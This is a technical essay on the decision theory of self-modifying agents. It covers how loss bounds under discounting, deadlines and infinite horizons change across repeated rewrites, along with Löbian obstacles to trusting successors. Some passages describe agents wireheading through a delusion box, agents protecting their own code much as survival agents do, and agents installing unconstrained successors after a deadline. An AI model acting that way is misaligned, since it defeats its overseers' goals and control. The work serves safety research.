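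Even when errors are independently random at each step, the expected loss in an unfavourable environment is about 11 units with ε = 0.01. The errors don't simply cancel out, because an agent that picks the option that looks best tends to pick one it has overestimated.

### What impatience costs

Theorem 13 deals with an agent that discounts too steeply. Suppose it uses γ = 0.99 when the correct value is 0.999. The worst case is a choice between two futures. One earns 1 per step for about the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards. The other earns nothing for those steps and 1 at every step after. With γ = 0.99, the weight on rewards halves about every 69 steps, so each future is worth about 50 and the agent may choose the first.

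With the correct factor of 0.999, the first future is worth about 67 units and the second about 933. The agent therefore loses 866.7 of the 1,000 units possible in principle, according to the theorem's exact formula. Even with γ = 0.995, the agent could lose about 742.

The paper's approximate formula has a sign error. It raises the correct discount factor to the power 1/lg γ, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Because γ is less than 1, this exponent is negative, and the formula gives a loss of about 1,143 units out of 1,000. The exponent should be −1/lg γ, which is about 69 here and is the half-life of the agent's weights. In the exact theorem, k is this half-life rounded up to a whole step.

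### Why these losses don't grow

An agent with a wrong utility function, belief or discount factor still optimises perfectly by its own mistaken standard. Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues applies to it, so its successors are as good as they could be by that standard. The limits in the table are therefore the same at step 10,000 as at step 1, whether or not the agent can modify itself.

Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for these agents than for an ε-optimiser. Their conclusion concerns how losses grow over time, and the agents' constant loss can still be large. At step 1, an optimisation error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.01 units, whereas a belief error of 0.01 may already cause a loss of about two-thirds of the total. Improving the agent's beliefs could be more urgent if its working life is short.

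The theorems also measure error differently. In Theorem 7, ε limits the shortfall over the whole future, while in Theorems 9 and 11 it limits the error at each step, which can accumulate over the agent's horizon. An ε of 0.01 therefore describes a much more accurate agent in Theorem 7 than in the other two.

### All four flaws together

Theorem 14 adds up the separate limits on loss. Only the term for imperfect optimisation depends on t, so only that term makes the combined limit grow. When γ is at least 1/2, Tětek and colleagues find an agent whose loss is at least an eighth of the sum, which suggests that adding the limits isn't far too pessimistic.

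The sum can be slightly too low because it adds losses measured with the agent's own discount factor to a loss measured with the correct one. Take the chain from before, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the correct factor is 0.999. From step 918 the agent earns nothing, so it loses all 1,000 units, measured with the correct factor. The bound in Theorem 14 is only 967 units, with 100 for imperfect optimisation and 867 for impatience. The 100-unit loss would be much larger if it were also measured with the correct factor.

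Tětek and colleagues observe that adjusting the agent's discount factor, γ, can sometimes improve the combined guarantee. A lower γ reduces the terms for wrong utilities and beliefs, because there is less future over which errors can accumulate. But it also increases the term for impatience and makes the optimisation term grow faster. Balancing these effects is sensible, but a designer should first convert all the losses to the correct discount factor.

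### A limit on each rewrite

Theorem 7 sets one error allowance for the agent at step 1 and no separate requirement for later versions. An agent could instead compare each proposed successor with its current policy. Tětek and colleagues don't analyse this rule, but a short derivation shows what it would achieve.

Let W(π, h) be the value from history h onwards if policy π stays in charge for good. Suppose the agent replaces π_n with π_{n+1} only if, after every later history h,

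W(π_{n+1}, h) ≥ W(π_n, h) − ε

Each rewrite then costs at most ε compared with keeping the current policy. Adding up n rewrites gives

W(π_{n+1}, h) ≥ W(π_1, h) − n·ε

The loss now grows linearly with the number of rewrites, and the discount factor doesn't affect how fast it grows. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a rewrite at every step, the agent has lost at most 9.17 units by step 918, compared with the 100 that Theorem 7 allows. A total loss would take at least 10,000 rewrites. An agent that seldom rewrites itself would be safer still, whereas under Theorem 7 a single rewrite at step 1 can ruin it.

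The condition has to hold after every later history. If it holds only at the moment of the rewrite, the agent can again accept losses that arrive late, and each rewrite allows a further loss. Suppose the first version is perfect, and each rewrite brings forward the date from which the agent will earn nothing, as far as it can with a loss of at most 0.01 measured at that moment. The agent then stops earning near step 460, in about half the time it takes in the chain of Tětek and colleagues.

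Linear growth therefore requires much more accurate foresight. At step 1, the agent has to know what a successor will be worth at step 918 to within 0.01 undiscounted units. Discounted to step 1, that is about a millionth of a unit, and an agent that could reliably detect such small differences would hardly need a tolerance of 0.01.

Testing each successor directly is one way to get a guarantee that accumulates over successive rewrites. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Under their rule, each candidate is tested on a sample of users' tasks. It replaces the current agent only if its gains on tasks the current agent fails exceed the most it could have lost on tasks the current agent handles well, after allowing for measurement error.

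Every accepted update then has a guaranteed minimum gain, unless the measurements were unusually misleading. Cai and colleagues prove that these gains add up over successive updates, as do the probabilities of a mistake. If each of 50 updates has a guaranteed gain of 0.002 and at most a 0.1% chance of misleading measurements, the final agent is better than the first by at least 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%. The result holds even if the updates aren't independent.

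The errors don't multiply here because every comparison uses the same tasks and the same scale of rewards, so a loss at the fiftieth update counts as much as a loss at the first. If the mix of tasks changes, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the total change. These agents also face a simpler problem than those in Theorem 7, because the tests measure rewards on individual tasks and not the value of an entire future.

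### Later work on repeated rewrites

No one appears to have extended or rebutted Theorem 7 itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites it alongside Everitt and colleagues' work on idealised agents. The survey treats it as an open question whether safeguards last when systems built on language models repeatedly revise and reuse their self-improvement mechanism.

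A related result shows that losses can escape notice even when the weights aren't geometric. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a program that faces a fixed set of tasks, each with a time limit. An automatic check accepts any new version that solves more tasks within the limit. The true score also counts tasks that the program solves after the limit.

Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first version solves all of them slowly, for a timed score of 0 and a true score of 10. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the tenth. The check accepts this version because its timed score has risen to 1, even though its true score has fallen to 9. After five such updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its timed score has risen to 5 while its true score has fallen to 5.

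Like the small weights on distant steps in Theorem 7, the time limit hides a loss from the test that decides whether to accept a successor. The damage in this example grows linearly, by one task per update, even though the test measures the timed score perfectly.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow solutions that the program has given up. A discounting agent could similarly judge its successors with a higher γ as well. Seen from step 1, the chain that fails at step 918 is only 0.01 units short of perfect with γ = 0.99, but about 400 units short out of 1,000 with γ = 0.999. Such checks may work less well against a system that learns when to expect them, and Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the losses could then grow.

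## What changes when utility is counted in full up to a deadline

The loss in Theorem 7 grows because a late unit of utility counts in full when the agent reaches that step, but very little at step 1. If every step up to a deadline has the same weight, the unit counts the same at both steps. Tětek and colleagues expected results without discounting to have stronger implications. They proposed analysing "the finite-time undiscounted case" and thought it might give more optimistic results than their own.

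No one appears to have published that analysis. In recent work on repeated rewriting, Wang and colleagues study statistical limits and ask when an agent can still learn after its rewrites, while Cai and colleagues ask when tested gains add up over a series of updates. But the bound for a deadline is easy to derive from the definitions of Tětek and colleagues, using the method of their proof.

### One allowance for the whole run

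Suppose every step from 1 to T has a weight of 1 and later steps have none. As in Theorem 7, the agent is an ε-optimiser at step 1, and L_t is its expected loss from step t on. The limit is now

L_t ≤ min(ε, T − t + 1)

The proof is the same, except that a loss of L_t at step t is also a loss of L_t when measured from step 1, so it can't exceed ε. The second limit holds because only T − t + 1 steps remain, and each adds at most 1 to the utility.

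The bound on expected loss is not divided by γ^(t−1) here, so it does not grow exponentially. With a deadline at step 1,000 and an ε of 0.1, the expected remaining loss is at most 0.1 at steps 2, 500 and 1,000.

The tolerance ε is an allowance for the whole run. Each mistake uses up part of it, lowering L_t by the mistake's expected loss. If the agent loses 0.06 units in its first 100 steps, it can lose at most 0.04 after that. A discounting agent also has an allowance, but late losses hardly reduce it. With γ = 0.99, losing all the utility available at step 918 uses up only 0.0001.

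The bound still applies only to averages, so an unlikely observation may lead to a total loss, but the deadline keeps such losses rare. The loss still to come is never negative, so if its average is at most 0.1, the chance that it is 10 or more is at most 1% at every step. For the discounting agent with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the same reasoning allows a 10% chance of losing at least 10 units by step 460 and gives no guarantee from step 689 on.

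Restoring the original policy also matters less with a deadline, because doing so at any step recovers at most ε on average. In the discounted chain, restoring it at step 918 would recover almost all the lost value. Human operators would still need a way to correct the agent's utility function or beliefs.

### Setting the tolerance fairly

An ε of 0.1 is a ten-thousandth of the total when 1,000 units are available but a thousandth when 100 are, so a fair comparison has to set ε as a share of the total. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar adjustment for agents that don't modify themselves. Because values often grow without limit as γ approaches 1, the paper limits the discount-weighted average shortfall per time step instead of the total shortfall. It also shows that the usual ε criterion loosens by a factor of 1/γ after a single step, the same growth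 as in Theorem 7.

Suppose three agents stop at step 1,000 and differ only in how they weight the steps before then. The table shows how many of the final steps each could waste entirely while staying within its tolerance.

| Tolerance as a share of total value | Equal weights | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 119 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 316 |
| 1% | 10 | 17 | 542 |

With equal weights, the three tolerances are 0.1, 1 and 10 units. With a tolerance of 10 units, the agent can make perfect moves up to step 990 and earn nothing from its last ten steps. Its remaining loss is then exactly 10 units at every step up to 991, so the bound can't be improved.

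With the same relative accuracy, the agent with γ = 0.99 could waste more than half of its run. It has the same deadline, so its poor result comes from discounting and not from an endless future. With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is about 1,000 steps and even the last step has a weight of 0.37, so the agent does almost as well as the one that doesn't discount. Equal weights are much safer than geometric ones only if the deadline is several effective horizons away.

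### Dividing the tolerance by the weight

The same derivation works for any scheme that attaches a fixed weight to each date. Let w_t be the weight of step t, with w_1 = 1. If the agent could have earned δ more at step t without losing anything elsewhere, then it is at least δ·w_t short as measured from step 1. This can't exceed ε, so

expected utility lost at step t ≤ ε / w_t

The value lost from step t on has the same limit if the agent counts step t in full. With geometric weights, this gives Theorem 7.

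The next table applies the rule to single steps, with ε set to one ten-thousandth of the total value in each case. No step can lose more than 1. The hyperbolic agent has permanently fixed the weight of each step t at 1/t. It also has a deadline, because without one the weights would have an infinite sum.

| Weight of step t | ε | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
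| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal up to step 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/t up to step 1,000 | 0.00075 | 0.00075 | 0.0075 | 0.075 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Equal weights give the weakest protection at step 1, where the agent may lose ten times as much as an agent that discounts geometrically. With the frozen hyperbola, the limit on this loss grows in proportion to t, slowly enough that the agent can't waste even its last step entirely.

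The rule doesn't protect a step with zero weight, because dividing by that weight gives no limit. It also doesn't cover a moving window, because the window's weights aren't attached to dates.

An agent may be able to waste one step long before it can waste every remaining step, which it can do only once all the remaining weights add up to ε or less. With γ = 0.99, the agent can waste a single step from step 460 onward and every remaining step from step 918. Under power discounting with weights of 1/t² and the same relative tolerance, it can waste a single step from step 78 onward, but it can't waste every remaining step until about step 6,080.

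### Wrong beliefs over a longer horizon

A deadline doesn't reduce the losses from the other flaws that Tětek and colleagues studied. If the agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose 0.02 per step, or 20 of 1,000 units over 1,000 steps. That is 2% of the total, the same share as with γ = 0.99.

Wrong beliefs do more damage when utility is counted in full up to a deadline. With γ = 0.99, the agent that underestimated a 2% risk of a permanent breakdown lost about two-thirds of the available value. With no discounting and a deadline at step 1,000, it earns about 49 of 1,000 units, so it loses 95%. The loss is larger because the long period after the breakdown, which discounting gave little weight, now counts in full.

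A deadline that comes too early is the counterpart of impatience. If the agent works towards step 1,000 when the correct deadline is step 2,000, it can lose at most 1,000 of the 2,000 units. It can lose that much when two plans are equally good up to step 1,000 and it picks the one that earns nothing afterwards.

### What happens after the last step

The proof for a fixed deadline showed that a perfect optimiser may install any successor at step T, even one with the opposite utility function. If the system keeps running, the agent's goal does not constrain which program takes over.

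The problem starts earlier for an imperfect agent. With a tolerance of 10 units, it may hand over to any program at step 990, because only ten steps still count.

Before the deadline, however, the agent has a reason to keep it. The 50-step rewrite that raises the yield from 0.5 to 0.6 per step is worthwhile only if more than 300 steps remain. With 200 steps left, the agent would gain 100 units by carrying on and 90 by rewriting its software. A successor with a later deadline might begin the rewrite, so a perfect optimiser wouldn't install that successor. A designer could therefore use a deadline to limit how far ahead an agent plans, and the agent would preserve this limit until step T, when a successor with no deadline is as good as any other.

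The agent's last ordinary moves may be more dangerous than its choice of successor. Suppose one move at step T earns 1 unit and wrecks the equipment, while another earns 0.99 and leaves everything intact. A perfect optimiser chooses the first. If modification-independence fails and installing a safe successor earns even 0.001 units less than installing a dangerous one, the optimiser installs the dangerous one.

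Designers could save the original policy and restore it at step T + 1 with a new deadline. The derivation would then apply to each term separately. But it compares the agent only with what is attainable from the state at the start of a term, and the previous version had no reason to leave that state in good condition. If the previous version wrecked the equipment, the restored policy might gain no utility and still count as a perfect optimiser. A comment on Heinisch's post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes a more general form of this problem, in which an agent that has an unlimited life but looks only a finite distance ahead will make infinitely large mistakes.

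By contrast, an agent with γ = 0.999 and no deadline, whose maximum total is also 1,000 units, keeps some protection for much longer. With a tolerance of 1%, it can't waste its whole remaining future until step 4,604. The agent with the deadline has a better guarantee through step 1,000 but none after that.

### Not knowing the deadline

An agent may know that its run will end without knowing when. Suppose that after each step an outside event ends the run with probability p, whatever the agent does, and that nothing counts afterwards. The agent reaches step t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1). If u_t is the expected utility of step t when the agent reaches it, the expected total is

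u_1 + (1 − p)·u_2 + (1 − p)²·u_3 + …

This is geometric discounting with γ = 1 − p, as in the interpretation that Lattimore and Hutter mention. The loss therefore grows exponentially again.

The growth is less worrying if the risk of stopping is real. Out of a million agents with a 1% chance of stopping after each step, only about 99 reach step 918. The chain of policies from the previous section earns nothing from then on, so each of these agents loses the 100 units it could still have expected to earn. Averaged over the million, the loss is about 0.01 units per agent. That is very little for someone who cares equally about all the agents' utility, but the loss is large for someone who particularly needs the long-lived agents to work, or for a designer who invented the 1% risk to make the mathematics easier.

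In general, the weight of a step is the probability that the agent will reach it. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any step from 1 to 1,000, the weights decline in a straight line from 1 to 0.001. If the agent may lose a ten-thousandth of the total weighted utility, it can lose either 0.1 units at step 501 or all the utility of step 951.

These schemes are time-consistent if the agent updates its probabilities correctly, because at each step it divides all the remaining weights by the same number, the probability of getting that far.

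Uncertainty about the risk of stopping gives later steps more protection. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of stopping after each step is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. An agent that reaches step 1,000 is almost certainly facing the lower risk, and the weights reflect this from the start. With a tolerance of a ten-thousandth, it can lose at most about 0.27 units at that step. An agent that used the average risk of 5.05% throughout could waste a whole step as early as step 122.

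If the agent always has some chance of continuing, the next step always has a positive weight, so a perfect optimiser never becomes indifferent to what its successor does there. An uncertain deadline therefore removes the indifference that a known deadline creates at step T, but weights that shrink over time again let an imperfect agent lose more at later steps.

All of this assumes that the agent can't affect when it stops. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may be able to prolong its own life, which makes the choice of utility values matter more. With a fixed deadline, subtracting 1 from the utility of every step lowers all totals equally and changes no decision. If the agent can choose when to stop, the same subtraction makes it want to stop as soon as possible, because each further step can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

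### The horizon functions of Orseau and Ring

Two papers from 2011 show how conclusions about self-modification can depend on the weights given to future steps. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring) studies agents that can rewrite their own code in an environment that can read it. In the companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the code as well. They define their agents by a utility function and a "horizon function", which gives the weight of each future step.

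| Agent | Utility of a step | Weight of a step n steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | 1 for n up to m, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once | (1/2)^n |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction | 1 for n up to m, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher when the history rules out more possible environments | 1 for n = m, otherwise 0 |
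| Survival | 1 if its code is still the original | 1 for n up to m, then 0 |

Hibbard restates the first four as discount functions of delay. Only the goal-seeking agent's weights are geometric, so it is the only one of the five with a time-consistent scheme. The others use a moving window or look at a single step that is always m steps ahead.

Ring and Orseau give each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its observations with any it chooses. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it starts using the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. This threshold depends on the average rewards, not on the length of the window. Ring and Orseau note that the discussion also holds for more general horizon functions.

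The goal-seeking agent's behaviour does depend on its weights. It uses the box because faking the observations that satisfy its goal takes less time than achieving it. Suppose faking them takes 5 steps and the real route takes 10. With weights that halve at every step, the agent uses the box once it gives the box a probability above 1/32, or about 3%. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 95%. If the agent counts every step equally up to a deadline and is certain to reach its goal in time, the box offers no advantage. It becomes attractive only if the real route might fail or take too long.

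Ring and Orseau say the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside. This agent gives most steps no weight, but it can still have a reason to act well at them, since its utility at the step that counts depends on everything it has learned by then. Because the step that counts keeps moving later, however, the agent could postpone an experiment forever. This could happen if only one experiment is left and the opportunity never expires, since the agent then gains as much by doing it at the next step as by doing it now.

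Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can also change the agent's code, an optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent. In the special case they consider, the agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box to produce zero reward. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as it keeps its code.

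This argument requires both agents to have the same horizon function. Suppose each agent can either have ten safe steps followed by destruction, or lose its code for one step and be safe from then on. A reinforcement-learning agent that counts only ten steps takes the first option, while a survival agent that counts a thousand takes the second. The moving window also matters, because it always leaves the agent with future rewards to protect. With a fixed deadline, the agent would have no reason to protect its code after step T.

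In Orseau and Ring's other thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, the agent receives maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton. Heinisch considers an agent that judges the present step by its present utility function and each later step by the function it will have then. This agent agrees if the later gains exceed the immediate loss, so its choice depends on how many steps remain.

For example, suppose accepting costs 0.5 units now and raises the utility of every later step from 0.9 to 1. The agent accepts if more than five steps remain before its deadline or, with discounting and no deadline, if γ is above 5/6. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues would accept even on the last step, because it judges the current step by the new utility function too and so sees no immediate cost.

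The offer might also be false. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* notes that an agent that wrongly believes the offer gets a very low payoff, because it can no longer act. If a simpleton earns nothing in the example above, an agent that accepts a false offer loses 0.9 units for each remaining step, or 5.4 units with six steps left and 900 with a thousand. A near deadline, which gives the agent less reason to accept, therefore also limits its loss if it does.

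## What goes wrong when an endless future is counted in full

An agent with a deadline has no reason to care about anything after its last step. If a designer removes the deadline and gives every step full weight forever, the agent may be unable to rank its policies, or may have no best policy to choose.

### Infinite totals

Without discounting, a perfect policy and a wasteful one can both have infinite totals, and a plain sum then ranks them equally. The sum can also ignore enormous risks. Suppose a rewrite would wreck the agent with a probability of 99.9999% and otherwise leave it earning 1 per step forever. A millionth of infinity is still infinity, so an agent that maximizes the expected total has no reason to refuse. Allowing a tolerance of ε doesn't help, because infinity minus ε is also infinity. Criteria other than a plain sum can rank some of these futures.

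The expected total can be infinite even if every possible run ends. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) includes a puzzle about a man with a lottery ticket that pays $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32 and $4 with probability 21/128. Each prize after that is twice as large as the one before and three-quarters as likely, so the expected prize is infinite.

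For one cent, the man can swap his ticket for a new one. If the old ticket pays $1, the new one pays $2. Otherwise, the new one pays twice as much as the old one with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. Whatever the old ticket pays, the new one pays at least 8/7 as much on average, so he swaps. But whatever the new ticket pays, the old one also pays at least 8/7 as much on average, so he pays another cent to swap back and ends up with his old ticket and two cents less.

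If two successors would each earn 1 per step for a random number of steps with these probabilities, an agent could lose utility in the same way by repeatedly swapping one for the other. With γ = 0.99, both successors have the same finite value, so the agent wouldn't give up utility to swap them.

### A button that pays more for waiting

There may be no best policy even when no total reward exceeds 1. Suppose a button works once and gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent presses it at step t. This is the growing prize from earlier, delayed by one step. Waiting another step always increases the reward, so no pressing time is best, and an agent that always waits gets nothing.

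With discounting, pressing at step t is worth γ^(t−1)·(1 − 1/t). Waiting from step t to step t + 1 multiplies this by

γ·t²/(t² − 1)

which is greater than 1 as long as t is less than 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that limit is 10, so steps 10 and 11 tie at about 0.822.

| Weights | Best step to press | Payment at that step |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.900 or 0.909 |
| γ = 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | about 0.990 |
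| γ = 0.999999 | 1,000 or 1,001 | about 0.999 |
| Equal, deadline at step 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Equal, no deadline | None | – |

As γ approaches 1, the best step at which to press comes later and later. The payments approach 1, but the policies come to resemble never pressing, which pays 0. A designer therefore can't find the right undiscounted policy by moving γ towards 1.

A sophisticated agent, which foresees its later choices but can't bind itself, has no consistent plan. From step 2 onwards, each version should press exactly when no later version will, because a later press is always worth more. Suppose the version at step 50 would press. Then no later version would. But if no version after step 51 would press, the version at step 51 should, which is a contradiction. If no version would ever press, all of them should. Letting the versions choose at random doesn't help. Lattimore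 and Hutter's proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't apply, because the value still to come never shrinks.

This gives an undiscounted agent a motive to rewrite itself. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues starts from a policy that is optimal after every history, and no such policy exists here. An agent that would otherwise keep waiting can earn 0.999 by installing a successor that presses at step 1,000 without reconsidering. A fixed policy that did the same would earn as much, but the agent didn't start with one.

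Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case with no upper limit on the payoffs. A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad. Each evening, before he collects his reward, he can take the same deal again. If he always accepts, he spends eternity in Hell. If he stops after n deals and gets no further offers, he ends up n good days ahead, so no number of deals is best. With γ = 0.99 per day, he should stop after 20 deals. With equal weights and a deadline after 300 days, he should stop after 100.

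### Satan's Apple

The best-known puzzle in the paper is Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She most wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

Satan points out that Eve should take piece 1 whatever she does about the rest. If she takes only finitely many others, she can have piece 1 without a penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and taking piece 1 gives her more apple. The same argument applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

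Suppose that staying is worth 0.9, the whole apple is worth 0.1, and piece n is 1/2^n of the apple. Taking only the first ten pieces is then worth about 0.9999, while taking every piece is worth 0.1.

If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Satan's argument is invalid. With finitely many pieces, some combination would be best, and it would have to include every piece that always makes her better off. But with infinitely many there may be no best combination, and here Eve can improve any finite selection by adding one more piece. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that when utility has an upper limit, she should simply get very close to it.

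If Eve decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she expects each choice to affect later ones. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she expects that taking piece 1 would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse piece 1.

But Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her present choice doesn't influence later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she still has a reason to take the next. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

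On this view, Eve can be perfectly rational and still end in disaster because she cannot bind herself. She needs to do so even though her values never change, whereas Ulysses needed to because he expected the Sirens to distort his.

### How much binding helps

In the button example, an agent that binds itself to press at step 1,000 gets 0.999, while one that always waits gets nothing. But the agent still has to choose which step to bind itself to. A later step is always better, as step 2,000 is better than step 1,000, so an agent that insists on the best plan can't choose one, and may put off binding itself as well.

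The agent also has to be willing to settle for less than the best. If it accepts a shortfall of 0.001, it can press the button at step 1,000 even if it hasn't bound itself, because waiting longer could gain it at most another 0.001. Similarly, Eve could refuse any piece that adds less than a billionth of a unit. Binding is therefore not the only remedy when utility has an upper limit. If the button paid t units at step t instead of 1 − 1/t, every choice would fall short by an unlimited amount, and a fixed tolerance would give the agent no reason to stop waiting.

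Binding also has to be extremely reliable in Eve's case. If she has an independent chance of 0.0000001 of taking each piece she meant to refuse, she will almost surely take infinitely many over an endless series. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier.

At the button, by contrast, the same unreliability helps. An agent that always intends to wait, but presses by accident with probability 0.0000001 at each step, will almost surely press eventually, probably after millions of steps. Its expected payment is about 0.999998.

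In another example, Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single choice affects whether he wins, so he may be indifferent every time and say "0" forever. Arntzenius and colleagues think he is irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but didn't. A discounted sum of utilities can't represent Fred's goal, because no finite stretch of his answers affects whether he wins.

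### Objections to the binding defence

Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory by arguing that a rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only when an agent can't bind itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. The principle seems to excuse too much. An agent with a moving window that never claims the growing prize would also do well if it could bind itself, but its discount scheme is obviously at fault.

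*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares Eve to someone with intransitive preferences, who might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can exploit such a person by charging for each exchange until they are back where they started. Eve is vulnerable to a similar scheme even though her preferences have no obvious defect. The problem is a "discontinuity at infinity", where each choice in a series looks like an improvement but the whole series leads to something much worse. The paper considers binding as a solution, along with theories of how an agent's deliberation develops over time.

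Others would question whether Eve should ignore what her choice indicates about her later ones. Suppose adviser 37 thinks the other advisers reason as he does. If he refuses his piece, he has reason to expect them to refuse theirs. Evidential decision theory counts this in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the argument because they accept causal decision theory, which considers only what an action brings about. The argument is more tempting for an agent that runs the same deterministic program in the same situation at every step, because all its versions will make the same choice.

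*Paradoxes and infinity*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises the search for practical lessons in such puzzles. No real agent makes infinitely many decisions in an hour, as Eve may have to. But an agent that reasons as if its future were endless can still do badly. If it keeps waiting at the button and its hardware fails at step 1,000, it gets nothing.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent may put off acting forever even when the best policy is obvious. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face exactly the same choice at the next step.

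The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about this in a 2013 report, *The Procrastination Paradox*.

This button has a best policy, unlike the one that pays 1 − 1/t, because pressing it at once achieves the goal in full. The problem is how each version of the agent reasons about the next version.

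Fallenstein and Soares study the problem in an agent that relies on proofs. Its default action here is to press the button, and a component suggests alternatives. The agent accepts an alternative only if the component proves that the alternative is at least as good as the default. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. The agent may be unable to predict the successor's choices. In another paper, *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares aim for reasoning that remains reliable even if later versions are far more intelligent.

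The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which applies to any formal theory strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a theory proves "if this theory proves claim C, then C is true", it can also prove C. A theory with an axiom saying that everything it proves is true could therefore prove every claim, including false ones. The agent could then prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button.

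Without the axiom, the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same theory, even if the successor is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle helps in the button example, because an agent that can't approve waiting presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

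They add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. It also has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing to run its present software. If its theory contained a contradiction, that software could prove anything and might approve the best possible rewrite. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its theory is consistent. Their proof that an agent can justify a rewrite therefore doesn't apply to the Gödel machine.

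### Finite and endless series of rewrites

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent with T7 can approve a successor with T6, which can approve one with T5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent has only T0, and it can't justify another rewrite this way.

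This ladder also limits procrastination. If the agent can justify waiting only by moving down one theory, it can wait seven times and must press the button at step 8. With a deadline, a finite ladder is enough in principle. For example, an agent that rewrites itself between consecutive steps of a 1,000-step run could start with T999.

An endless run needs an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a series, but its theories, though consistent, prove some false statements. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a series whose theories prove only true statements, provided standard set theory is consistent.

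In this series, theory Tn is ordinary arithmetic plus one extra axiom: if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then the next theory is consistent. A program can check any particular n, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove that every n passes, because that would prove set theory consistent. If arithmetic could prove this, an argument like Löb's would show that the series contained a contradiction.

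Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs about goals such as "never destroy the world". If the successor proved that the world would never be destroyed and this was false, the world would end at some particular step. In a world that a computer can simulate, a calculation up to that step would also disprove the claim, so the theory would be inconsistent. This argument fails for "someone will eventually press the button". Someone might still press it after any finite wait, so no such calculation can disprove the claim.

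Discounting puts the agent's goal in a form that this method can handle. Fallenstein and Soares show that if a proposed action has a lower discounted value than the default, the agent can discover this by examining finitely many steps. Suppose γ = 0.99, the default earns 0.5 per step, and the proposal earns nothing. After 100 steps, the proposal could still earn at most 36.6 discounted units, but the default earns more than that in its first 132 steps. An agent that discounts can therefore justify an indefinite series of rewrites.

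The method requires the weights on future steps to have a finite sum that the agent can calculate. Either discounting or a deadline can provide this. If all steps have equal weight and there is no deadline, the agent still has an unlimited amount to gain after wasting any number of steps, so it can't use the method to show that a proposal is bad.

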